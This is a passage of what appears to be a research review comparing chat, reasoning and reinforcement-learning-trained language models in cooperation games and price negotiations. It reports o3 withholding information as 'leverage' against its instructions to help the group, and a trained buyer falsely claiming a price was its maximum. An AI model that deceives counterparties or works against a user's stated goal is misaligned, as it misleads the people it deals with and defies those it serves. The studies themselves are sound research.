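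In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with up to 40 past rounds visible and the benefits of cooperation at their highest, the base models cooperated 54% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16% after supervised fine-tuning and 12% after the final stage, so most of the fall came from imitating examples, before any reinforcement learning. But the base models cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the benefits were, as a player choosing at random would, so their 54% may reflect a failure to use the payoffs more than a willingness to cooperate. Most of the final stages also used preference tuning, so the averages are little evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning, but they do show that ordinary chat model training can reduce cooperation.

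Written reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the agents could see more of their shared history. The decline was often smaller when the agents answered without step-by-step reasoning. But fine-tuning one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences raised its cooperation rate with 80 past rounds visible by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

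The team chose those examples for their style of reasoning, not their final decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may have learned partly to cooperate and partly to think ahead. The effect carried over to three games outside the training examples, including one with renamed options, so the model had not simply memorised which option to pick. Whether reasoning lowers cooperation seems to depend on whether the agent considers one round or the whole relationship.

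### A repeated game with optional sanctions

Human groups often sustain cooperation by rewarding contributors and punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment with people to test whether language models do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to give another member one extra token or to take three away. The prompts included the rules and the history but gave the agents no goal.

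If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round. If everyone kept everything, each would earn 40.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
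| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four chat models contributed more than any reasoning model, and Llama-3.3-70B roughly matched the human average of 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The chat models became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative, and nearly all except GPT-4o-mini chose the group with sanctions. Groups of o1-mini drifted towards contributing nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but the team could afford only one run of each.

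In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that free-riding was the best strategy because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. But o1-mini had the option of joining the group that could, and did so only 28% of the time. It treated the lack of enforcement as fixed, though this was partly the result of its own choice of group.

Results from o3-mini complicate the conclusion that reasoning undermines cooperation. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens across three settings of increasing reasoning effort, whereas GPT-4o contributed less when it reasoned in steps. The trend for o3-mini is uncertain because the model was run only once at high effort.

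Models that contributed more did not always earn more. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment lowers the group's total earnings because each token spent on it removes three more, and o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most, although it contributed five tokens less than Llama-3.3-70B. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, so even the chat models that matched human contributions used a different balance of reward and punishment.

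### Newer models defect with reasoning on or off

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in *CoopEval* and found that the gap between chat and reasoning models had nearly disappeared in one-shot games. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a version of the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players name prices and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

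Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

GPT-4o also appeared in Li and Shirado's experiment, where it cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The instructions can explain much of the difference between its results in the two studies, but its weights can't. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and asked all but Gemini with reasoning off to think step by step. The prompt may also explain some of the newer models' defection.

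Only Gemini 3 Flash provides a clean test of reasoning on and off, because the supposedly non-reasoning Qwen model also reasoned in steps when prompted. Gemini's results were nearly identical in the two settings, for which there are at least three possible explanations. First, the instruction to maximise points may have been enough to produce defection without any reasoning. Second, training may have made defection the model's immediate response, so it no longer needed to work out the answer. Tewolde and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, in which developers now train all their models on reasoning that earlier models wrote. Third, the game may be too easy to show a difference, because the model defected almost every time in both settings.

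Reward training may therefore affect cooperation even if turning reasoning on or off makes little difference. The results show that GPT-4o's near-total cooperation in 2025 was a poor guide to newer models, even when those models answered without reasoning.

The newer models did cooperate when the rules made it worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms to the games: contracts, mediators, repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners who could see one another's records. Each agent proposed terms for the contracts and mediators, and the agents voted on which proposal to use.

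In the team's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator chooses for players who delegate their decision to it. It can cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone, so neither player gains by refusing to delegate when the other does.

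Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The average was 0.07 without a mechanism, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Records of past behaviour helped less when partners changed, with averages of 0.32 and 0.23 for two versions of that mechanism. The models' justifications for cooperating mostly referred to their own gain.

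With mediators, a disposition to cooperate was less useful than the ability to understand an agreement that rewarded cooperation. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without a mechanism but did worst with mediators, scoring 0.24. It sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still picked an action partly at random to remain unpredictable. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86 with its reasoning on or off.

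Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out GPT-4o and reduced average payoffs further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it raised payoffs almost to the level of full cooperation.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all the games so far, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff, at least in the short term. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a game where it does not. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece for free and keep its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

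A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, the smaller o3-mini 50%, DeepSeek-R1 46%, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

A low score could mean that the agents refused to share or that they managed their tasks badly. To separate these explanations, the team automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's total, so it could do the tasks. It reached 15% when the system sent all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, so its main failure was in sharing.

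The same test is less conclusive for o3-mini, whose low score is weak evidence that it refuses to help. It reached only 17% when the system made the requests, but in the ordinary version it answered about 95% of the requests it received and completed far more tasks. The automatic requests may have changed its behavior or been too many for it to handle.

The agents' written thoughts support the finding about o3. About 39% of o3's thoughts mentioned deliberately withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game involved no buying or selling. Written reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts, but here it matches what the agents did.

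A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. Explicit instructions to request, share and submit promptly raised the number by 83%. These results suggest that o3 could change its behaviour easily but did not reliably answer requests when given only the general goal of group revenue.

Sharing would not have changed o3's own payoff, and the instructions gave it a reason to share, so payoffs do not explain why it withheld. Withholding looks more like a bargaining tactic used where there was nothing to bargain over. The experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning produced that tactic, because it did not include a version of o3 from before that training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared readily.

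### How far these games stand in for bargaining

An agent driven by its own payoff gains by defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but loses by walking away from a worthwhile deal. It could therefore defect in every such dilemma and still reach deals at a high rate, so a fall in cooperation does not predict a fall in agreements.

A model's behavior in the cooperation games also does not predict the price it would negotiate, because none of these games has an opening offer, a series of concessions or a private limit. A model that keeps its points in a public goods game may still be easy to anchor or may give up its limit under pressure. The ultimatum game does involve dividing money, but Li and Shirado tested only which offers models would accept, not which they would make.

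The dilemmas are a better guide to what happens around a negotiation. Once a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price, the seller must decide whether to deliver what it promised and the buyer whether to pay. Without enforcement, this can be a prisoner's dilemma. Negotiations over several issues also depend on sharing information. A seller that reveals it cares more about the delivery date than the price may make a better deal possible, but it also gives the buyer an advantage. Agents that treat information as leverage even when sharing it does them no harm may find fewer of these better deals.

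The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested come closest to commercial bargaining, because the agents propose terms that become binding once everyone accepts them. These contracts increased the total gain but did not always divide it evenly. In the public goods game, each player would get 1 point if nobody contributed and 1.5 if everyone did. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.64 with its reasoning off, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice. Even among models that all defected without a contract, some accepted terms that favoured the others.

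### Exploitation or a correct reading of the instructions

Whether defection counts as exploitation depends partly on the model's instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points in a single game with no communication. Defecting is the correct response, since the other player has made no promise and the model has no evidence that the other player will cooperate. A person given the same instructions could defect without being exploitative. The models also accepted binding contracts, which suggests that they were following the payoffs and not trying to harm anyone.

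Li and Shirado did not ask for any particular result, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out a goal, so defection in those experiments reveals more about what a model does by default. Defection in a single round still isn't clear evidence of exploitation, because a model may treat any game with points as a request to score as many as possible. In the repeated games, o1 could see that GPT-4o had contributed in earlier rounds. When o1 still kept its own points, it gained from cooperation that it had good reason to expect, which fits the definition of exploitation better, although o1 also became slightly more cooperative over time.

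In the information game, o3's behaviour is better described as a failure to follow the user's goal than as successful exploitation. It went against the instructions, which were to help the group, and o3 gained nothing from its partners' losses.

None of these experiments tests the clearest case of exploitation, in which a model promises to cooperate, its partner relies on the promise, and the model then defects. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defection remains the highest-scoring choice in a one-shot dilemma even when players can exchange non-binding messages. A model told only to maximise its points might therefore break its promise. If it also broke the promise when its user had asked it to deal honestly, a narrow reading of the instructions could not explain the defection.

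## Chat, reasoning and bargaining-trained models in price negotiation

Liu and colleagues tested chat models and reasoning models as buyers in the same price negotiation. They also tested a chat model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the prices it obtained. Their results help separate the effect of letting a model reason before it speaks from the effect of rewarding it for the deals it makes.

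### The game, the reward and the training

The products came from a dataset of 930 Amazon listings. Both sides saw the description and the list price, but only the buyer was given its budget and only the seller its cost. They had six rounds to agree. In each turn, a model wrote a private thought, a short message and a formal action, such as an offer or an acceptance. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price it could, so a high score is a sign of bargaining skill rather than motive.

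The buyer's reward for a completed deal was

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

If the budget is $56 and the cost is $23.24, the surplus is $32.76. A buyer that pays $30 earns a reward of 0.79, while one that pays the full $56 or fails to reach a deal earns 0. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. For some products the budget was lower than the cost, and the best the buyer could do was walk away.

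The team trained the buyer from an "Instruct" version of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The starting model counts as a chat model here because it answers without long reasoning, though the "Instruct" label doesn't rule out some earlier outcome-based training. The seller was a copy of that starting model, with its weights kept fixed. For each of 60 updates, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, for a total of about 31,000 negotiations. Training used no KL penalty.

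### Effects of reasoning and of direct training

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer and a range of other models against the seller used in training, on 128 new products with four negotiations for each.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.354 | 84.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
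| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0.261 | 85.9% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0.324 | 91.8% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning off | 0.286 | 78.1% | 40.3% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning on | 0.234 | 77.5% | 34.9% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | −0.063 | 58.4% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 0.117 | 67.0% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | −0.218 | 52.9% | 5.0% | 25.4% |
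| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | −0.007 | 66.8% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, before bargaining training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, after bargaining training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 closed more deals and stopped offering more than their budgets, but they paid about the same prices. The rise in GPT-5.4's deal rate is well beyond chance, but its reward rose by only about one and a half standard errors, so that gain is less certain. DeepSeek's figures with reasoning on are slightly inconsistent, because a 91.8% deal rate multiplied by a 32.7% share per deal gives a reward of 0.300, not the reported 0.324. Its actual share per deal may be nearer 35%, which would still be a small gain.

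Reasoning helped smaller models mainly by keeping them within their budgets. Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in a quarter of its negotiations with reasoning off and in 6% with reasoning on. Each such offer lowered the reward by a full point, so this change accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.21 rise. Reasoning did not help gpt-oss-120b, which closed about as many deals with reasoning on but at worse prices.

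Direct training had a much larger effect on price. The chat model's share per deal rose from 24% to 84%, and its deal rate from 73% to 92%. That deal rate may be close to the maximum, because some products had no price that suited both sides, and three of the best untrained buyers also reached 91% or 92%. A reasoning model of the same size, Qwen3-30B with reasoning on, did no better overall than the untrained chat model.

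"Reasoning off" in this game means no long reasoning. The format still required a brief private thought before every message, and switching reasoning off does not undo earlier training. Even so, the results show that a model can reason at length about a purchase and still leave most of the surplus to a fairly weak seller. After training on about 31,000 negotiations, a chat model no longer left most of the surplus to the seller.

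### Greed, deadlock, concession and persuasion

In one test, the product was a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer wrongly reasoned in private that this was within its budget. It then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer gained nothing. In two messages, the buyer had opened high, revealed its limit and treated that limit as a target, much like the early agents that Deng and colleagues observed.

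Liu and colleagues divide the training that followed into four phases. In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned that lower prices earned more reward, and its opening offers fell sharply. The penalty for exceeding the budget nearly eliminated offers above it within the first few updates.

Between updates 12 and 20, the buyer opened so low that the seller kept refusing. The deal rate reached its lowest point and conversations grew longer. The average reward stopped rising because many failed negotiations with zero reward offset a few excellent deals.

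From update 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and resumed closing deals. Its opening offers then fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed around 90%.

By the end of training, the buyer opened at $10 for the same cologne and said that money was tight. The seller refused and said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30, falsely calling it the most it could pay. The seller agreed, which left the buyer with $26 of the $32.76 surplus, or 79%.

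Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. They did not test a buyer that made the same offers without the messages, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the offers. In the cologne example, the buyer's arguments were simple, and the seller mentioned $30 in its first reply. The buyer may mainly have learned how low an offer this seller would eventually accept.

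The deadlock phase also resembles the stubbornness of the Craigslist agent that He and colleagues trained in 2018. But Liu and colleagues' seller refused often enough that never conceding was unprofitable, and the buyer learned to concede a little.

### Unfamiliar and difficult sellers

A buyer trained against one seller may have learned only that seller's weaknesses, so Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, which it had not faced in training. They also gave the original seller three new personalities, in which it begged for a better price, insulted and threatened the buyer, or refused nearly every offer.

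The surplus shares reported for the trained buyer in these tests are not comparable with the 83.9% in the first table. Against GPT-5.4, for example, the buyer's reported share and its reward are both 0.408, although a quarter of the negotiations failed, so the share must be an average over all negotiations, including failures. Dividing it by the deal rate gives a share of about 54% per deal.

The next table avoids this problem by using rewards and deal rates. The seller's total is the deal rate minus the buyer's share of the surplus across all negotiations, so it also counts failed negotiations as zero.

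| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Deal rate | Seller's total | GPT-5.4 as buyer: reward | Deal rate | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 92% | 15% | 0.40 | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 73% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 7% | 0.38 | 89% | 51% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 23% | 0.23 | 64% | 41% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 27% | 0.03 | 7% | 4% |

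The GPT-5.4 buyer's results against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the detailed appendix. The main text gives lower rewards of 0.126 and −0.001 and does not explain the difference.

Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer earned about half as much as it had against its training partner. It still earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, so some of what it learned carried over, but it closed fewer deals. This is expected when both sides hold out for good terms and neither knows the other's limit.

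As a buyer, GPT-5.4 split the surplus almost evenly with the original seller but kept only about 20% in each deal when the seller was a copy of itself, so it does not always settle near an even split. A public list price above the buyer's budget may have helped the stronger seller by giving both sides a high starting figure.

Whether toughness helped the seller depended on the buyer, which complicates the earlier finding that friendly agents do better than hostile ones. Against GPT-5.4, insults reduced the seller's total from 52% to 41%, mainly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Against the trained buyer, the same insults raised the total from 15% to 23%. Refusing nearly everything worked even better against the trained buyer but was disastrous against GPT-5.4. The instructions to insult or refuse probably changed the seller's prices as well as its tone, so these results do not measure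 the effect of tone alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that untrained reasoning models show "artificial empathy" towards a begging seller. GPT-5.4's results offer little support for this, because its share of the surplus per deal was 41.9% with the begging seller and 43.8% with the original one. The trained buyer took about 91% of the surplus in each deal with the begging seller, but it lost many more deals than with the original.

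All of these opponents were language models, and Liu and colleagues did not test the buyer with people. People had often walked away from the reward-trained negotiators of 2017 and 2018.

### A seller with several buyers

Largely the same team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), later reversed the roles in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. They trained a seller that had one item and three possible buyers. It could send seven messages in all and no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to choose whom to pursue. The buyers' budgets were 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. All three opened at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller could infer little about their budgets from their first offers.

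All the buyers used the bargaining-trained buyer model from the first experiment, so every untrained seller faced opponents that had learned to bargain for profit. Qian and colleagues did not run this kind of mixed game.

The seller's reward was its profit as a fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price, with a maximum of 1. The seller received 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered to sell below cost or broke another rule. The "margin" in the table is the same fraction, averaged over completed deals. A surplus share would use the buyer's budget instead of the list price.

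| Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Margin per deal | Deals with the highest-budget buyer | Negotiations ended by a price below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.046 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.123 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | −0.041 | 53.9% | 19.2% | 35.5% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0.016 | 50.8% | 14.8% | 34.6% | 3.1% |
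| Kimi-K2.6, reasoning off | −0.101 | 49.2% | 12.0% | 39.7% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6, reasoning on | 0.077 | 63.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | −0.386 | 16.0% | 5.5% | 51.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | −0.021 | 35.9% | 6.2% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, before bargaining training | −0.151 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, after bargaining training | 0.580 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

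Reasoning raised the reward in all four pairs. For Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-30B, it did so mostly by preventing sales below cost and producing more deals. Every untrained seller kept less than a fifth of the margin in either setting.

The dialogues show how the trained seller did better. In one example, it was selling a baby product with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. Before training, it spoke to one buyer and accepted $19. After training, it asked all three buyers for the full list price and watched how they responded. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

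The seller learned its skills in a different order from the buyer in the first experiment, which had first learned to bargain greedily. The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals, though at poor prices. It learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price only after about 30 of its 72 updates. This order evidently depends on the agent's role and opponents, so the same agent could look timid or aggressive depending on when its developer stopped training it.

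A second test qualifies the finding that reasoning leaves prices unchanged. Liu and colleagues gave each seller five buyers and nine messages, and let the buyers choose their own opening offers. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.1's margin per deal from 26.2% to 42.1% and the average number of buyers it contacted from 1.1 to 3.8. It sold to the highest-budget buyer less often, so its better prices did not come from finding richer buyers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6 showed no such gain.

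The trained seller's lead also shrank in this test. It earned 0.540, compared with 0.400 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. The highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer in 64% of cases, which made it easier for untrained models to choose a buyer. The buyers were also not very new to the trained seller, because they came from three points in a single training run.

A third experiment, *Learning to Sell* (2026), gave the seller several interchangeable products and several buyers who each wanted at most one. Untrained models again tended to settle early and close many deals at the expense of profit. A 30-billion-parameter seller trained to maximise its surplus matched or beat models with more than a trillion parameters.

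### Price limits and reasoning effort in a supply contract

Most other studies of untrained models compare different products without varying reasoning within one model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared products and also varied reasoning within one model. Its buyer and seller bargained over the quantity of goods and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, each of nine models played against a copy of itself.

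GPT-4o-mini accepted agreements that lost money for one side in 36.2% of its negotiations. The rate was 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and close to zero for the other six models. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only chat models, and the other seven were reasoning models. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps models keep to their limits. However, the two chat models were also the oldest, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

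The cleaner test varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. When reasoning effort rose from low to high, the average negotiation shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, though the fall in share could be due to chance. Buyer and seller were the same model at the same setting, so if extra reasoning made both tougher bargainers, the effects could cancel out and leave the split unchanged. The result is therefore weaker evidence about bargaining power than Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which only the buyer changed.

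### How untrained reasoning models divide the surplus

The same contract game offers some evidence that reasoning models still tend towards equal division. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of a deal's value each side would lose with every round of delay. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, its predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers received 40% on average. When the seller was much less patient, the buyer's predicted share was about 91%, but buyers received 71%. All nine models deviated from the predictions towards an equal split.

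The split also varied by developer. Buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus in negotiations between OpenAI models, 50% between Google models and 70% between Alibaba models. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer received 91%. It was the weakest seller against the leading models from the other two companies, keeping 27%. All three leading models were reasoning models, so knowing that would have helped little in predicting the price.

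*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a house sale in which the models gave the buyer more of the surplus than people typically did. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and both knew the asking price of $240,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Two chat models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, settled at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. The chat model GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500, and o4-mini, the only reasoning model, settled at $226,300.

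This comparison includes both chat and reasoning models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models also differ in other ways. o4-mini's price fell between those of the chat models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but testing four small models isn't enough to establish that.

They also tested whether the models used a strong bargaining position, and the reasoning model o4-mini did not. When the prompt gave the buyer a good alternative and plenty of time, o4-mini's typical price should have fallen, but it rose to $235,000, the most the buyer could pay.

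### Knowing what the other side wants

A model might fail to use an advantage because it doesn't recognise the advantage or because it can't turn it into better offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in negotiations over a car. The two sides had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one side's prompt stated which terms mattered most to the other side.

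Informed agents took in the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities in their written reasoning with over 70% accuracy. But when only the seller was informed, its result fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal). The informed seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return.

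Both models in the study, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, so the study contains no comparison with chat models. It does show that models that reason at length can still be accommodating. The prompts told agents that "making a deal is important", which encourages concessions, but they also told informed agents never to give away for free what the other side valued.

The team required agents to plan each offer by naming something to concede and something to demand in return, but this did not solve the problem. Among informed Qwen3-235B agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. Liu and colleagues' buyer did not need such a template because it was trained on whole negotiations and rewarded when a series of offers worked. A template only improves the form of each offer separately.

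### Opening offers in newer models

In the car negotiations, the opening price predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Illusion of Rationality*, which repeated the NegotiationArena experiments with six newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargained against copies of themselves 100 times. The rank correlation between the first proposal and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that a higher first proposal always came with a higher final price.

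Part of that correlation may come from how the team measured prices. It expressed both the opening and the final price as a position between the two sides' limits, which changed from game to game. Suppose a seller always opens at 60 and always settles at 50. Those prices become 1.00 and 0.75 with limits of 20 and 60, but 0.50 and 0.25 with limits of 40 and 80. Both measures fall even though the opening price never changed and so could not have caused the difference. This could plausibly have happened here, because the models often opened at the same round numbers, especially 50, whatever the seller's cost.

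In the study by Ríos and colleagues, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and made especially large gains against the chat model GPT-4.1 mini. However, these models differ in much more than reasoning, and the study did not test the same model with and without reasoning or compare matched models. This study and the car experiment show that opening and final prices remain closely linked in newer models, but they do not show how much a different opening price would have changed the final price.

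## How the reward shapes what a trained negotiator learns

Liu and colleagues rewarded a buyer for its own profits, and it became a much harder bargainer, but that result comes from one reward and one training partner. Three other studies from 2026 used different rewards and partners, and in one of them reinforcement learning made most of the models softer bargainers.

### Which habits won among leading models

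Before training any models, Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament to see which bargaining habits worked. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, and the seller always named the first price. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 products. The table covers the 400 products for which some price was acceptable to both sides.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller | Seller's opening (multiple of cost) | Seller's concession per round |
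|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% | 3.04 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% | 2.06 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% | 2.07 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% | 1.97 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% | 2.14 | 54% |

o3 had both the largest share and the highest deal rate in each role, even though a tough bargainer might be expected to lose more deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, then conceded slightly faster than the others. If an item cost the seller $100, these averages mean o3 would ask $304, then $192, then $141, while GPT-4.1 would ask $207, then $151, then $125. After two concessions, the buyer has seen o3's price fall by more than half, but o3 is still asking for more than GPT-4.1.

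Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. A high opening price gives the seller room to find out how hard the buyer will resist. o3 took 88% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% when selling to a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, which may have shown sellers how much it could pay. Its fast concessions explain its poor prices better than they explain its low deal rate, because the team measured concessions only in negotiations that ended in a valid deal.

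A seller could take a large share without opening high. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about the same level as the weaker sellers but conceded more slowly, and it took nearly as much as o3 while closing slightly fewer deals. Five models are too few to show which habit caused which result, and their instructions all recommended ambitious openings. The two strongest models were reasoning models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, can also reason.

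When no price suited both sides, sellers still sold at a loss to o3 in 5% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% or less with every other buyer. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, while o3 never did against itself. Pushing sellers into such losses is one sign of exploitation, though o3 was instructed to maximise its own gain.

### Imitation made models tougher and reinforcement learning reversed it

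The team then trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the first stage, the models imitated negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself using the same strategic advice. Imitating these examples could make a model tougher because they showed a reasoning model playing strategically rather than the habits of human negotiators. In the second stage, the models bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned from their results through GRPO.

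The table shows results against GPT-4.1 before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is deal rate times surplus share.

| Model and role | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Share of all available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
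| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases and usually lowered the deal rate. The 8B buyer started out so weak that imitation improved both its surplus share and its deal rate. Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of these changes. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, which was not an opponent in training.

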